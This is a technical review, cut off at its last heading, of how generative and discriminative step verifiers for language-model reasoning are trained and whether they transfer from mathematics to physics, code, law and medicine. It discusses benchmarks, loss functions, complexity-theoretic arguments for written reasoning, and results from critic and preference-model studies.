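# Generative and Discriminative Step Verifiers Outside the Subjects They Were Trained On

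## How the two kinds of step verifier work and what transfer means

A step verifier, or process reward model, is a language model that judges the individual steps of a written solution. The solution usually comes from another language model, the solver, which works through a problem in short steps or paragraphs. Developers first used step verifiers to rank finished solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes their later use in guiding a search through partial solutions and in supplying rewards when training a solver by reinforcement learning. An outcome verifier returns one verdict on the whole solution, whether or not it works through the steps first.

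Step verifiers come in two kinds. A discriminative verifier scores each step in one pass, without writing any text. A generative verifier writes out a check before giving its verdict. Developers make both by further training a pretrained language model, called the base model, on steps labeled right or wrong.

Most of those labels are in mathematics. People would also like to check a model's reasoning in medicine and law, but expert labels there are scarce and cost more. Verifiers are therefore more useful if they transfer, meaning that they work well on subjects absent from their verification training. Writing out a check might help a verifier transfer by letting it apply a general checking skill to the new subject. Or it might only help the verifier draw on what its base model already learned about that subject, in which case any gaps in that knowledge would remain.

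### Step labels and PRM800K

A step label records whether one step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. In the best-known collection, PRM800K, human annotators gave about 800,000 of these labels to a model's solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. The training portion has roughly 712,000 labels on 98,000 solutions (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Process Reward Models That Think*). Most verifiers in research on transfer were trained on PRM800K or a filtered part of it, so their verification training included no labelled steps from chemistry or contract law.

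Steps that come after the first mistake are hard to label. If a step finds x = 2 where the right value is 3, every later line may be valid algebra about the wrong number. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, gave this as their reason for building a test of finding only the earliest error. Developers usually cut off the training signal at the first error too, assuming that every step after it is also wrong.

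Which step counts as the first error depends on the labeling convention. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues treat an unexplained step as wrong only if the gap undermines the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a justification, whether or not the step is true. Its developers think this difference explains most of their verifier's performance gap on ProcessBench, though they have not tested this directly. Over three checkpoints of one training run, the verifier flagged a step before the reference step 158, 236 and then 379 times. This increase fits their explanation but does not confirm it, because the training data changed between the first two checkpoints.

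*VersaPRM* (2025) extends the labeling convention to many subjects outside mathematics. It counts a step as good only if someone could confirm it from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. A step that takes extensive effort to confirm counts as bad, even if it is true. The labels came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model that was given the correct final answer, so a verifier trained on them learns partly from what that model classifies as correct in law or biology.

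### How a discriminative verifier scores a step

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. For each step t in a solution of T steps, the verifier takes as input a prefix consisting of the question and steps 1 to t. It outputs a score pₜ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that step t is correct. This type of language model processes text from left to right, so one pass over the full solution yields the scores for all its prefixes.

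Training compares each score with the step's label zₜ, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Write T′ for the position of the first wrong step, or of the last step if none is wrong. The loss for one solution is the average binary cross-entropy up to that point:

loss = −(1/T′) × Σ [ zₜ log pₜ + (1 − zₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T′

A term is close to zero when the score is near the label and grows steeply as the score nears the opposite label. Suppose a three-step solution goes wrong at its last step, and the verifier's scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The three terms are −log 0.9, −log 0.8 and −log 0.7, or about 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36 with natural logarithms, which average 0.23. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the first two scores and lower the last. Some developers use squared error instead, or labels between 0 and 1, or train on pairs of steps where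 one is better than the other.

Ranking whole solutions requires one score for each. This is usually the minimum of the step scores, here 0.3, which treats a solution as no sounder than its weakest step. Lee and colleagues also tried the average, the product and the last step's score, and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead overall. Khalifa and colleagues used the last step's score for their discriminative verifiers, so published results do not all use the same rule.

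Some verifiers compute the score with a classifier head, a small added layer that turns the base model's internal state into a number. Others keep the base model's ordinary vocabulary and use the probability of a label token, such as "+" for a correct step. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a label token. It prompts the model to judge whether the current step is logically correct, takes the probability of the positive label word as the step's score, and ranks eight candidate solutions by their lowest step scores.

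*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classifies label-token models as generative because they rely on the base model's ability to predict the next token. For questions about transfer, it is more useful to distinguish verifiers that write a check before the verdict from those that don't. Under that distinction, label-token models are discriminative.

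### How a generative verifier writes a check and scores it

A generative verifier outputs ordinary text. Khalifa and colleagues give a typical example from their verifier, ThinkPRM. The problem asks for the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block after a unit cube is cut from one corner. ThinkPRM recomputes the original area as 40 and marks that step correct. After some back-and-forth over whether the cut changes the area, it finds that the block loses three unit faces and gains three, and it accepts the solver's claim that the total stays the same.

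To train such a verifier, a developer needs many written checks, but labelled datasets contain only labels. The developer therefore prompts a strong reasoning model to write checks and keeps those whose verdicts match the known labels, a method called consensus filtering. For a step verifier, every step verdict up to the first wrong step has to match. Khalifa and colleagues sampled checks of PRM800K solutions until 1,000 had passed, using only about 8,000 step labels in those 1,000 checks. They also required a readable verdict on each step and limited the length of the checks.

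The filter compares only verdicts, so a check that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason can still enter the training set. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some of these spurious checks may remain. The filter is weakest on flawless solutions, where a check that approves every step without examining any passes as easily as a careful one. It works better on solutions that contain an error, because the check has to approve the good steps and stop at the error.

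The verifier then learns to reproduce the surviving checks word by word. If a check consists of tokens v₁ to v_L (a token is a word or a piece of one) and x stands for the question and solution, the next-token loss is

loss = −(1/L) × Σ log P(vᵢ | x, v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1, …, L

Only a few of those L tokens give the verdict. Nearly all of the training signal teaches the verifier how to write a check by restating the step, redoing the calculation, comparing the results and drawing a conclusion. A discriminative verifier gets one bit per step, the label, with no example of how to reach it. This difference is the main reason to suspect that a generative verifier might learn a method that also works in other subjects.

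At test time the verifier writes its check, and the text ends with a question such as whether the solution is correct. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. The model samples its text with some randomness, so a second check of the same solution may give a different score. The usual remedy is to average the scores of several checks. Three checks that score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 give an average of 0.65. Lee and colleagues averaged 16 checks per solution in mathematics and 10 in their tests across subjects. Khalifa and colleagues note that single scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, in which case averaging comes close to counting votes among the checks.

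In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative verifier that reasons about each step and runs code to test it before judging. Running code catches arithmetic errors well but helps much less when the doubtful claim is about a statute or a drug. Lee and colleagues left verifiers that run code out of their comparison because these designs do not extend directly to legal or medical questions.

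### Generative step verifiers and generative outcome verifiers

A generative outcome verifier also writes out a check, which may go through the solution line by line, so its output can look almost the same as a generative step verifier's. The difference is that a step verifier has to judge each step correctly, while an outcome verifier only has to judge the final answer correctly.

Lee and colleagues prompt the outcome verifier to act as a teacher of the subject, grade the solution step by step, and then say whether the answer is correct. In one of their law examples, the question is whether a shopper must warn a stranger about a falling display case. The verifier reviews the solver's reasons for dismissing the other options, considers whether some jurisdictions impose a duty to rescue, and ends with a single yes. They prompt the step verifier to give a separate verdict on every step. In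 an example about whether a court would admit evidence of a pedestrian's habits, it marks each of four steps correct and then approves the solution. It was trained to stop at the first wrong step and answer no.

Filtering follows the same division. For an outcome verifier, it keeps a check if the single verdict on the solver's answer is correct, no matter how many steps the check misjudges.

An outcome verifier and a step verifier should therefore disagree about a solution in which the solver makes a mistake and recovers. If a solver drops a minus sign in its second step, corrects it in its fifth, and ends with the right answer, an outcome verifier should accept the solution and a step verifier should reject it at step two. Correct answers reached through a wrong step are more common on harder problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, expert annotators found a wrong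 step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems from GSM8K, 18.8% of those to MATH problems, and, in the two olympiad-level sets, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Some of these solvers recovered from their errors and others were lucky, but in both cases a test that rewards right final answers will tend to favour the outcome verifier.

### Choosing an answer with verifier scores

The most common test of a verifier is whether it improves a solver's answers. The solver attempts each question several times, and the verifier's scores determine which answer to submit. Best-of-N submits the highest-scoring of N solutions. A weighted majority vote adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and submits the answer with the largest total.

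Best-of-N and the weighted vote can choose different answers. Suppose four solutions end in the answers A, A, B and C, and the verifier scores them 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. Best-of-N picks B because it has the highest single score. The weighted vote picks A because its two scores add up to 0.8, which is more than B's 0.7.

In this example the weighted vote picks the solver's most frequent answer, which a plain majority vote would have picked without a verifier. When the verifier misjudges a single solution, weighted voting will often still select the right answer because the solver reached it in several other solutions. With best-of-N, one confident mistake by the verifier is enough to get the question wrong. Papers do not always use these names consistently. Khalifa and colleagues report most of their results as best-of-N but select the answer by weighted vote, whereas Lee and colleagues'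 best-of-N figures use the single highest score.

Under either rule, the verifier only has to rank good solutions above bad ones. It could do that without finding an error, by giving low scores to solutions with implausible final answers. Testing whether a verifier can locate a mistake requires a dataset with labelled steps.

### ProcessBench and the tests in other subjects

ProcessBench is the standard dataset of that kind in mathematics. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open-weight models. For each solution, the verifier must give the position of the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, gave them reference solutions, and required three to agree on each label, using up to five annotators per solution. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions. The first three annotators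 agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the dataset.

The headline score is an F1 computed as the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier correctly locates the error, and the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. This differs from the usual F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty × accuracy on flawless) / (accuracy on faulty + accuracy on flawless)

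A verifier that finds the right step in 60% of faulty solutions and passes 90% of flawless ones scores 72. One that approves everything has accuracies of 0% and 100% and scores zero. Lee and colleagues use the same 3,400 solutions but ask only for a yes or no on the final answer, at a threshold of 0.5, so their F1 figures are not comparable with scores for locating the error. Error recall (the share of wrong steps that a verifier flags) and false alarms (its flags on correct steps) are also useful wherever steps have labels.

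Three other datasets recur in tests of transfer:

- MMLU-Pro contains ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 categories, among them law, psychology, chemistry, history, economics, health, engineering and computer science.
- GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, including 86 in physics that Khalifa and colleagues used on their own.
- LiveCodeBench contains programming problems that a solver answers by writing code, with new problems added over time to limit the chance that a model has already seen them.

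All three supply questions and a way to mark the final answer, but none has expert labels for the steps of a solver's work. They can show whether a verifier helps choose better answers in a new subject, but not how it helps.

### Two wrong steps in a medical solution

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, needs a second drug at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. The patient weighs 70 kg. A question asks for the dose and for a way to reverse the warfarin before surgery. The solver's answer contains these two steps:

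1. "70 kg at 5 mg/kg gives 300 mg."
2. "Protamine reverses warfarin."

Both are wrong. The dose should be 350 mg. Protamine reverses heparin, another blood thinner. Doctors usually reverse warfarin with vitamin K and clotting factor concentrates.

Anyone who can multiply can show that the dose is wrong without knowing any medicine, because both numbers are in the text. A generative verifier trained only on mathematics has processed thousands of similar steps. It can write that 70 × 5 = 350, compare that with 300 and reject the step. A discriminative verifier has to detect the same mismatch in a single pass.

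Nothing in the text counts against the protamine claim. It is grammatical and consistent with the rest of the solution, and protamine does reverse a blood thinner. Refuting the claim requires outside knowledge. If the base model firmly associates protamine with heparin, writing a check may bring this out, because describing what protamine does leads the model to mention heparin, which conflicts with the claim. If the base model lacks the fact, it may write that warfarin is an anticoagulant, that protamine reverses anticoagulants, and that the step is therefore correct. This check reads just as carefully as a sound one. Writing more does not help, since the model can't infer that vitamin K reverses warfarin from the patient's weight or the wording of the question.

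If the solver wrote the protamine step because it learned that false claim in training, a verifier built from the same base model probably learned it too and will accept the step. The verifier is least useful for catching shared errors like this one, which are also the errors the solver most needs checked.

The order of the steps also matters. A verifier that stops at the first error rejects this solution at the dose and never checks the protamine step. A test that scores only the earliest error would count this as a success without measuring how well the verifier judges pharmacology. To measure that, a researcher would have to correct the dose and run the verifier again.

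### Two hypotheses about transfer

According to the first hypothesis, training on mathematics teaches a general checking skill. This skill covers the parts of verification that don't depend on facts about a subject, such as redoing calculations, comparing a claim with what came before it, and checking whether a conclusion follows. A verifier that has learned it should catch errors in any subject, including ones like the wrong dose.

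The rival hypothesis is that a verifier works in a new subject mainly because its base model already knows something about that subject. On this view, the knowledge behind the verifier's judgements comes from pretraining, and verification training teaches the model to express those judgements in a usable form. The verifier would therefore have the same gaps in knowledge as its base model.

The hypotheses lead to different expectations:

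| Test | General checking skill | Inherited knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a mathematics-trained verifier with its own base model, prompted to check, in a new subject | The trained verifier catches clearly more errors | Training adds little once both give readable verdicts |
| Compare subjects | Performance holds up even where the base model answers questions badly | Performance rises and falls with the base model's own accuracy |
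| Sort errors by type | Gains from training concentrate on errors that the text alone exposes | The verifier catches factual errors only where the base model has the fact |
| Put the missing facts in the prompt | Little changes, because facts were not the main limit | Error recall improves sharply |
| Check solutions from a solver with the same base model | Recall stays about the same as with other solvers | The verifier accepts more of the solver's factual errors |

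Both can be partly true, as the medical example suggests. The same verifier could reject the dose using a skill it learned on mathematics and pass the protamine claim because its base model lacked the fact. How much each contributes would then vary by subject. A checking skill applies to much of a physics solution that is mostly derivation, but to very little of a diagnosis that depends on recall.

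Better results for generative verifiers in a new subject do not by themselves favour either hypothesis. In this field, an out-of-domain test uses a subject absent from the verifier's verification training, but the base model's pretraining may have included many textbooks on that subject, such as pharmacology. A verifier that writes may simply be better at retrieving their content. Part of any gap between the two kinds may also come from how the discriminative verifier is trained. Pan and colleagues argue that training a scoring head can distort the representations that a base model formed in pretraining, and so weaken it on unfamiliar data. If they are right, a label-token verifier should be less affected, because it has no added head.

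## The argument that writing gives a verifier more computation, and its tests in related models

A generative verifier also performs more computation than a discriminative one before it reaches a verdict. It runs its network once for every token of the check, and each run can build on the tokens already written. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that some judgements need more computation than a single pass through the network can perform. If they are right, writing out the check should help in every subject, because the limit comes from the network's design rather than its training data.

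Some researchers have tested the idea on critics, which are models that read a partial solution and predict the solver's chance of finishing it correctly. Others have run similar comparisons on preference models, which predict which of two answers is better. Neither kind of model labels steps as right or wrong, so the results are only indirect evidence about step verifiers.

### Why a single pass may be too shallow

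Most language models are transformers, networks that send their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer problem gives each layer more tokens to process but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations that one pass can carry out in sequence stays the same.

Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with a class called TC⁰, the set of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that write no reasoning inside TC⁰.

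The class P contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of sequential steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Theorists believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but they have not proved it. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, because every other problem in P can be translated into any of them with little computation. If P is larger than TC⁰, no single pass can solve a P-complete problem at every input length.

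Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that predicting success can be this hard. One of their examples is in effect a game played on a logic circuit. The player sees the circuit's wiring, computes one gate per move, and is rewarded if the final gate's value is 1. A shallow circuit can choose the best move at each point. Predicting the reward before the first move is much harder because it requires working out the final gate's value from the wiring alone, which is P-complete.

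Shan and colleagues apply this result to scalar critics, which output one number in one pass. The application is loose because Feng and Zhong's theorem is about the best achievable reward in decision problems built for the proof, while a critic predicts how often a particular solver succeeds on ordinary mathematics questions.

Writing lifts the limit because the model can store intermediate results in its text. In the circuit game, it could write down the value of each gate and read those values back later. The benefit depends on how much the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer gains little when the number of written steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. When the number is proportional to the length itself, the transformer can recognize every regular language, meaning any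 pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. With polynomially many steps, it can solve every problem in P.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the effect in small transformers. The task was to combine a sequence of up to 128 elements from a group of 60, much like working out which way an object faces after a series of rotations. Networks that wrote the running result after every element were always right. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60. Writing the result only after every few elements did not help either. Networks that wrote nothing could follow the sequence for about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

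### What extra computation can add to a check

Checking steps is often easier than predicting success, because a step verifier is given the steps it checks, while a critic has to allow for steps the solver hasn't written yet. He et al. work out what this means for process reward models that score in one pass. If every step follows from the problem and a few earlier steps by a short computation, one pass can check all the steps in parallel and combine the results.

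A verifier that uses a single pass fails when a step leaves out a long computation. A solver tracing a computer program, for example, might record a variable after each iteration of a loop, so the verifier has many small checks to make. If the solver gives only the value after 40 iterations, the verifier has to redo the loop. If the argument is right, generative verifiers should help most on solutions that skip long calculations. They probably help less for this reason in law or medicine, where many steps are short inferences from known facts.

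Real checks are also short. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that when the limit on written steps grows at least as fast as the input, raising it to a slightly higher power lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. Any such limit on a check's length therefore prevents transformers from solving some problems. Researchers know the minimum length for only a few problems. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists multiplication, which in one simplified type of transformer needs a number of steps at least proportional to the input length. It also cites evidence that longer reasoning is associated with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific questions, so writing more does not guarantee a better verdict.

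Shan and colleagues limited their writing critic to 1,024 tokens, and it used about 300 on average. In theory, a fixed limit removes the advantage of writing, because any constant number of passes still amounts to a constant-depth circuit, as He and colleagues prove. That circuit is hundreds of times deeper than a single pass, so the critic may still gain a lot on problems of ordinary size. But the theory can't predict how much, and Shan and colleagues list this gap between theory and practice among their limitations.

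Extra computation also cannot supply a missing fact, such as which drug protamine reverses in the earlier medical example. The theorems apply to problems whose input determines the answer, as a circuit's wiring determines its output. They do not cover how a verifier's mistakes build up over a long solution, which is the subject of other theorems.

### Scalar and writing critics built from the same base models

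Shan and colleagues built both kinds of critic from Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All the critics predicted the success of one fixed solver, Qwen3-8B-Base. The scalar critic has a new linear layer that returns a number. The writing critic keeps the model's ordinary output layer, writes an analysis and ends with an integer from 0 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1.

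They estimated the true values by cutting solutions to 1,024 held-out problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset, into 14,190 partial solutions and having the solver finish each one 16 times. If the solver reaches the right answer in 4 of its 16 attempts, the estimated value is 0.25, and a critic that predicts 0.45 has a squared error of 0.04. They averaged these squared errors, and they trained each critic ten times with different random seeds.

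The scalar critics had about the same error at every size, and their results varied sharply from seed to seed. The writing critics had lower error at every size, improved steadily as they grew, and varied much less. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the scalar critics' worse results, because the researchers searched for the best learning rate and training length for each scalar critic but used one setting for all the writing critics.

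Shan and colleagues had predicted that scalar critics would gain little from size, since a larger transformer is still inside TC⁰, but the theory doesn't strictly require this. A complexity class describes how difficulty grows with input length. At any fixed length, a deeper network can do more in one pass, as He and colleagues found with networks of two, four and eight layers. The way scalar critics learn could also explain the flat curve.

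The researchers then tested trained critics on three other datasets. MATH-500 is a mathematics set easier than DeepScaleR, and AIME24 is a harder one. Only GPQA, the graduate-level science set, is outside mathematics.

| Dataset | Shift from training data, as rated by Shan and colleagues | Scalar critic's error | Writing critic's error | Reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 0.0135 | 20.3% |
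| MATH-500 | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 0.0515 | 39.3% |
| AIME24 | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 0.0275 | 52.5% |
| GPQA | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 0.0283 | 48.5% |

After taking square roots, the scalar critic's typical error on GPQA is about 24 percentage points, and the writing critic's is about 17.

The writing critic was also better at ranking, which is closer to how developers use verifiers. Given eight candidate continuations of a mathematics solution, it picked the most promising one 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the scalar critic and 12.5% for chance. The benefit to the solver was smaller. After reinforcement learning with the writing critic, the solver averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks. Three runs with a scalar critic averaged 50.9% and used a little under half as much computation per training step.

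### Whether "transferable patterns" explain the gain

Shan and colleagues conclude that the writing critic judges reasoning by "transferable patterns rather than distribution-specific memorization". This is close to the hypothesis of a general checking skill, but their results support it only weakly.

The gain does not clearly grow with distance from the training data. They rate GPQA as the most distant set, but the relative reduction in error is largest on AIME24 and the absolute reduction is largest on MATH-500. Errors on different datasets are hard to compare because they depend on how much the solver's success rate varies. If a solver fails almost every problem in a set, a critic can achieve a low error by always predicting a low success rate. They also report no spread across seeds for these figures, although the scalar critics' results depended heavily on the seed in the earlier test.

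The critics differed in the information they received as well as in whether they wrote. The writing critic's prompt stated the solver's size and average success rate. When the researchers removed these hints, its error on mathematics rose from 0.051 to 0.058, nearly half the distance to the scalar critic's 0.0666. If the prompt also gave the correct average for GPQA, the writing critic, unlike the scalar critic, had a useful starting point on an unfamiliar subject.

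The writing critic also began its training on analyses written by GPT-5, a much stronger model. These analyses added little to its accuracy in mathematics, where a critic trained without them had an error of 0.056 rather than 0.051. GPT-5 itself had an error of 0.129 with the same hints, so the writing critic must have gained much of its accuracy from the solver's actual results. However, Shan and colleagues report this comparison only for mathematics, and analyses from a general-purpose model might help more on science questions.

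A more basic problem is that predicting success differs from checking steps. Suppose a solver takes a correct first step on a problem that it solves one time in ten. A good step verifier accepts the step, but a good critic returns 0.1. Shan and colleagues prompt the critic to assess the problem's difficulty, infer the solver's ability from the partial solution, and look for progress, errors or confusion. It could predict success on GPQA by recognizing hard questions and hesitant writing, without finding any mistakes. They give one example of error detection, in which the critic lowers its estimate from 0.6 to 0.1 when the solver wrongly discards a valid answer, but they did not measure how often this happens.

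Their comparison also can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of the scalar critic's added layer, which Pan and colleagues argue might damage what the base model learned in pretraining. Some studies of preference models can help separate these effects because they include a model that keeps the ordinary output layer but writes no reasoning.

### Preference models that write and preference models that only label

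The standard preference model is scalar. It gives each answer a score r, and training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, which shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared a scalar model with one they call generative. They built both from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained them on the same preference data. The "generative" model reads the two answers together and outputs a single label, A or B. It writes no reasoning, so it resembles the discriminative label-token verifiers described earlier.

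The scalar model was more accurate on held-out data of the same kind as the training data (69.3% against 66.8%), but the label-token model was more accurate on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons (80.0% against 74.1%). The order also reversed with a 3-billion-parameter base model. A model can therefore have an advantage on unfamiliar data without writing out any computation.

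Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the ranking loss, which they think makes a scalar model overfit. One of their tests fits the idea that scalar training damages the base model. When they added a loss term that continued training the model to predict ordinary text, the 8-billion-parameter scalar model's RewardBench score rose from 74.1% to 77.4%. But the same change lowered the smaller model's score from 72.8% to 71.2%. Reading both answers together may also have helped the label-token model.

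Another of their experiments measures how much a model gains from training on unlabelled text about a subject. Their full method first trains a model to write pairs of answers, with no indication of which is better, and then trains it to compare them. They tried this on summaries, with 5,000 labelled comparisons in each case. Accuracy was 56.5% without the unlabelled stage, 67.4% when the unlabelled text was a general mixture with the summaries removed, 71.6% with the full mixture, and 74.7% with summaries alone. The benefit of training on summaries supports the hypothesis that a verifier relies on inherited knowledge. But text without summaries still added about 11 points, so much of the gain was not specific to the subject.

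In *Generative Reward Models*, an early study that included all three designs, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested whether writing adds anything beyond this. They trained scalar, label-token and writing models on UltraInteract, a set of comparisons in mathematics, code and logic. On held-out pairs, the scalar and label-token models reached about 94% and the writing model 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the writing model scored 87.2%, the label-token model 70.8%, and the scalar model did worse than chance. The writing model's score came from a majority vote over 32 samples, but voting added only about 5 points on RewardBench, so voting explains only part of the writing model's lead.

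UltraInteract already covers several kinds of reasoning, so these questions tested transfer to a new dataset more than to a new subject. The rest of RewardBench, which covers chat and safety, is a harder test. Training on reasoning improved the writing model's judgement of reasoning by 10.6 points, but on chat and safety the trained model scored 75.0%, compared with 78.0% for the same base model when simply prompted to write a judgement. This is evidence against a checking skill that works in any subject, although good chat answers depend on taste as well as correctness.

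Mahan and colleagues also trained models on general chat comparisons. The writing model scored 81.9% on RewardBench, and the label-token model scored 78.9%. Most of the difference came from the safety questions, and the two were about equal in the other categories.

The source of the written reasoning used in training made a large difference to transfer. The best writing model learned from its own reasoning, by comparing samples that led to right and wrong choices. Another version learned from justifications written by a model that had been given the right choice. It matched the best model on familiar data but did worse than the untrained base model on RewardBench. Training entirely on GPT-4's reasoning also transferred poorly, giving 70.5% on RewardBench against about 77% for a comparable model trained on its own reasoning. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a model can imitate another's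 reasoning on familiar questions but departs from it on new ones. This is a concern for generative step verifiers, which often learn from checks written by a stronger model, though that model usually isn't given the labels.

Better ranking may also bring little benefit when developers use the scores as rewards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a scalar and a writing preference model on the same comparisons, and the writing model ranked answers much better. But a chat assistant trained with the probability of the writing model's label as its reward scored 31.4% on the AlpacaEval2 benchmark, barely above the 30.5% with the scalar model. Rewards based on the writing model's rankings raised this to 36.4%. One reason they give is that label probabilities tend to collapse after the model writes out its reasoning, which hides how much better one answer is than another. Generative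 step verifiers that take their score from the probability of "Yes" could have the same problem.

### Errors that a model can detect but not describe

Writing out a check can also lose information. A model may detect that an answer is wrong without being able to explain why, and a verdict based on its written check would miss the error. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured this gap between detecting and explaining flaws at OpenAI. They trained each model to answer questions, to judge with a yes or no whether an answer has a flaw, and to write a critique that names a flaw. Because the same model learned all three tasks, any information it used to judge an answer was in principle also available when it wrote a critique.

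For each question, the model produced two answers. The researchers compared the answer that its yes-or-no judgement favoured with the answer that its critiques favoured. A critique counted only if a person confirmed it or, for artificial tasks, a program did.

Selecting answers by the yes-or-no judgement gave better results than selecting them by critiques in summarizing passages and in 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver assigns true or false to variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Critiques gave better results in six-digit addition and in RACE, a reading-comprehension test. On summaries, the gap between the two methods was about the same for larger models. The comparison favors critiques, because a model can propose a doubtful flaw and leave the person to reject it, so the true gap on summaries may be larger than the measured one.

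The 3-SAT result is consistent with the complexity argument. A shallow circuit can check a proposed solution because it can test all the clauses in parallel, so one pass is enough in principle. Naming the broken clause adds no computation the task needs, and it gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

Saunders and colleagues' models gave their yes-or-no judgement before writing the critique, so writing it could not improve the judgement. A generative verifier writes its check first, and when it produces its verdict, it can still use the solution as well as that check. It could therefore reject a step even if the check identifies no error. But it probably learns from its training examples to give the verdict that the check supports, in which case it will accept a step whose error it can't describe.

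Some of the cues a model detects but can't describe may be of little use in a new subject. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model judging summaries might recognize the style of a writer it has learned makes more mistakes. That cue would raise accuracy on familiar data but wouldn't help with summaries by other writers. Relying on such cues could help explain why scalar preference models did best on familiar data and worst elsewhere. It can't be the whole explanation, because the label-token model in *GRAM* also did better on unfamiliar data without having to describe flaws.

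## Verifiers tested outside the subject they were trained on

A more direct test than those on critics and preference models is to train a step verifier on mathematics and use it to choose among a solver's answers in physics or code.

OpenAI ran an early test in the opposite direction, from code to other tasks. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues described CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. They asked people to insert bugs into model-written programs and rate the critiques, then used those ratings for reinforcement learning. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and most of those tasks did not involve code. It also reported some problems that didn't exist. The training on code may not explain these results, since the underlying model could probably criticize ordinary answers already.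 McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with people and with ChatGPT, but not with a verifier that only returns scores.

### ThinkPRM on physics and code

Khalifa and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier more directly. They built both from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model already trained to write long chains of reasoning before it answers. They trained the generative verifier, ThinkPRM, on the 1,000 filtered checks and the discriminative verifier on the whole PRM800K training set, which has almost 90 times as many step labels. All the labels came from mathematics.

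In physics, the solver Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote up to 32 solutions to each of 86 GPQA-Diamond questions, and its accuracy was 8 points higher with ThinkPRM than with the discriminative verifier. In code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs for 200 LiveCodeBench problems, and its accuracy was 4.5 points higher with ThinkPRM.

Those margins amount to about 7 of the 86 physics questions and 9 of the 200 code problems. If a verifier's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.6, this is 5.3 points in physics and 3.5 in code. If the two verifiers' results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 7.5 points in physics and 4.9 in code, so neither margin would be distinguishable from chance.

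The results are not independent, however, because both verifiers choose among the same solutions and probably agree on most questions. The comparison depends on the questions that only one of them gets right. Suppose ThinkPRM was right on seven physics questions that the discriminative verifier got wrong, and the reverse never happened. Two equally good verifiers would produce a split that lopsided about once in 64 tries. If instead ThinkPRM alone was right on 12 questions and the discriminative verifier alone was right on 5, the margin would be the same, but equally good verifiers would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Khalifa and colleagues do not report the split. ThinkPRM's lead in both subjects is somewhat reassuring, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

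The 8-point margin also comes from the test with 32 candidates, the largest number, where the discriminative verifier's accuracy fell sharply. The fall is surprising because Khalifa and colleagues chose answers by weighted vote, which usually protects against a few overrated solutions. Either the verifier gave high scores to many solutions that shared a wrong answer, or part of the fall is noise.

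### Whether writing or lighter training made the difference

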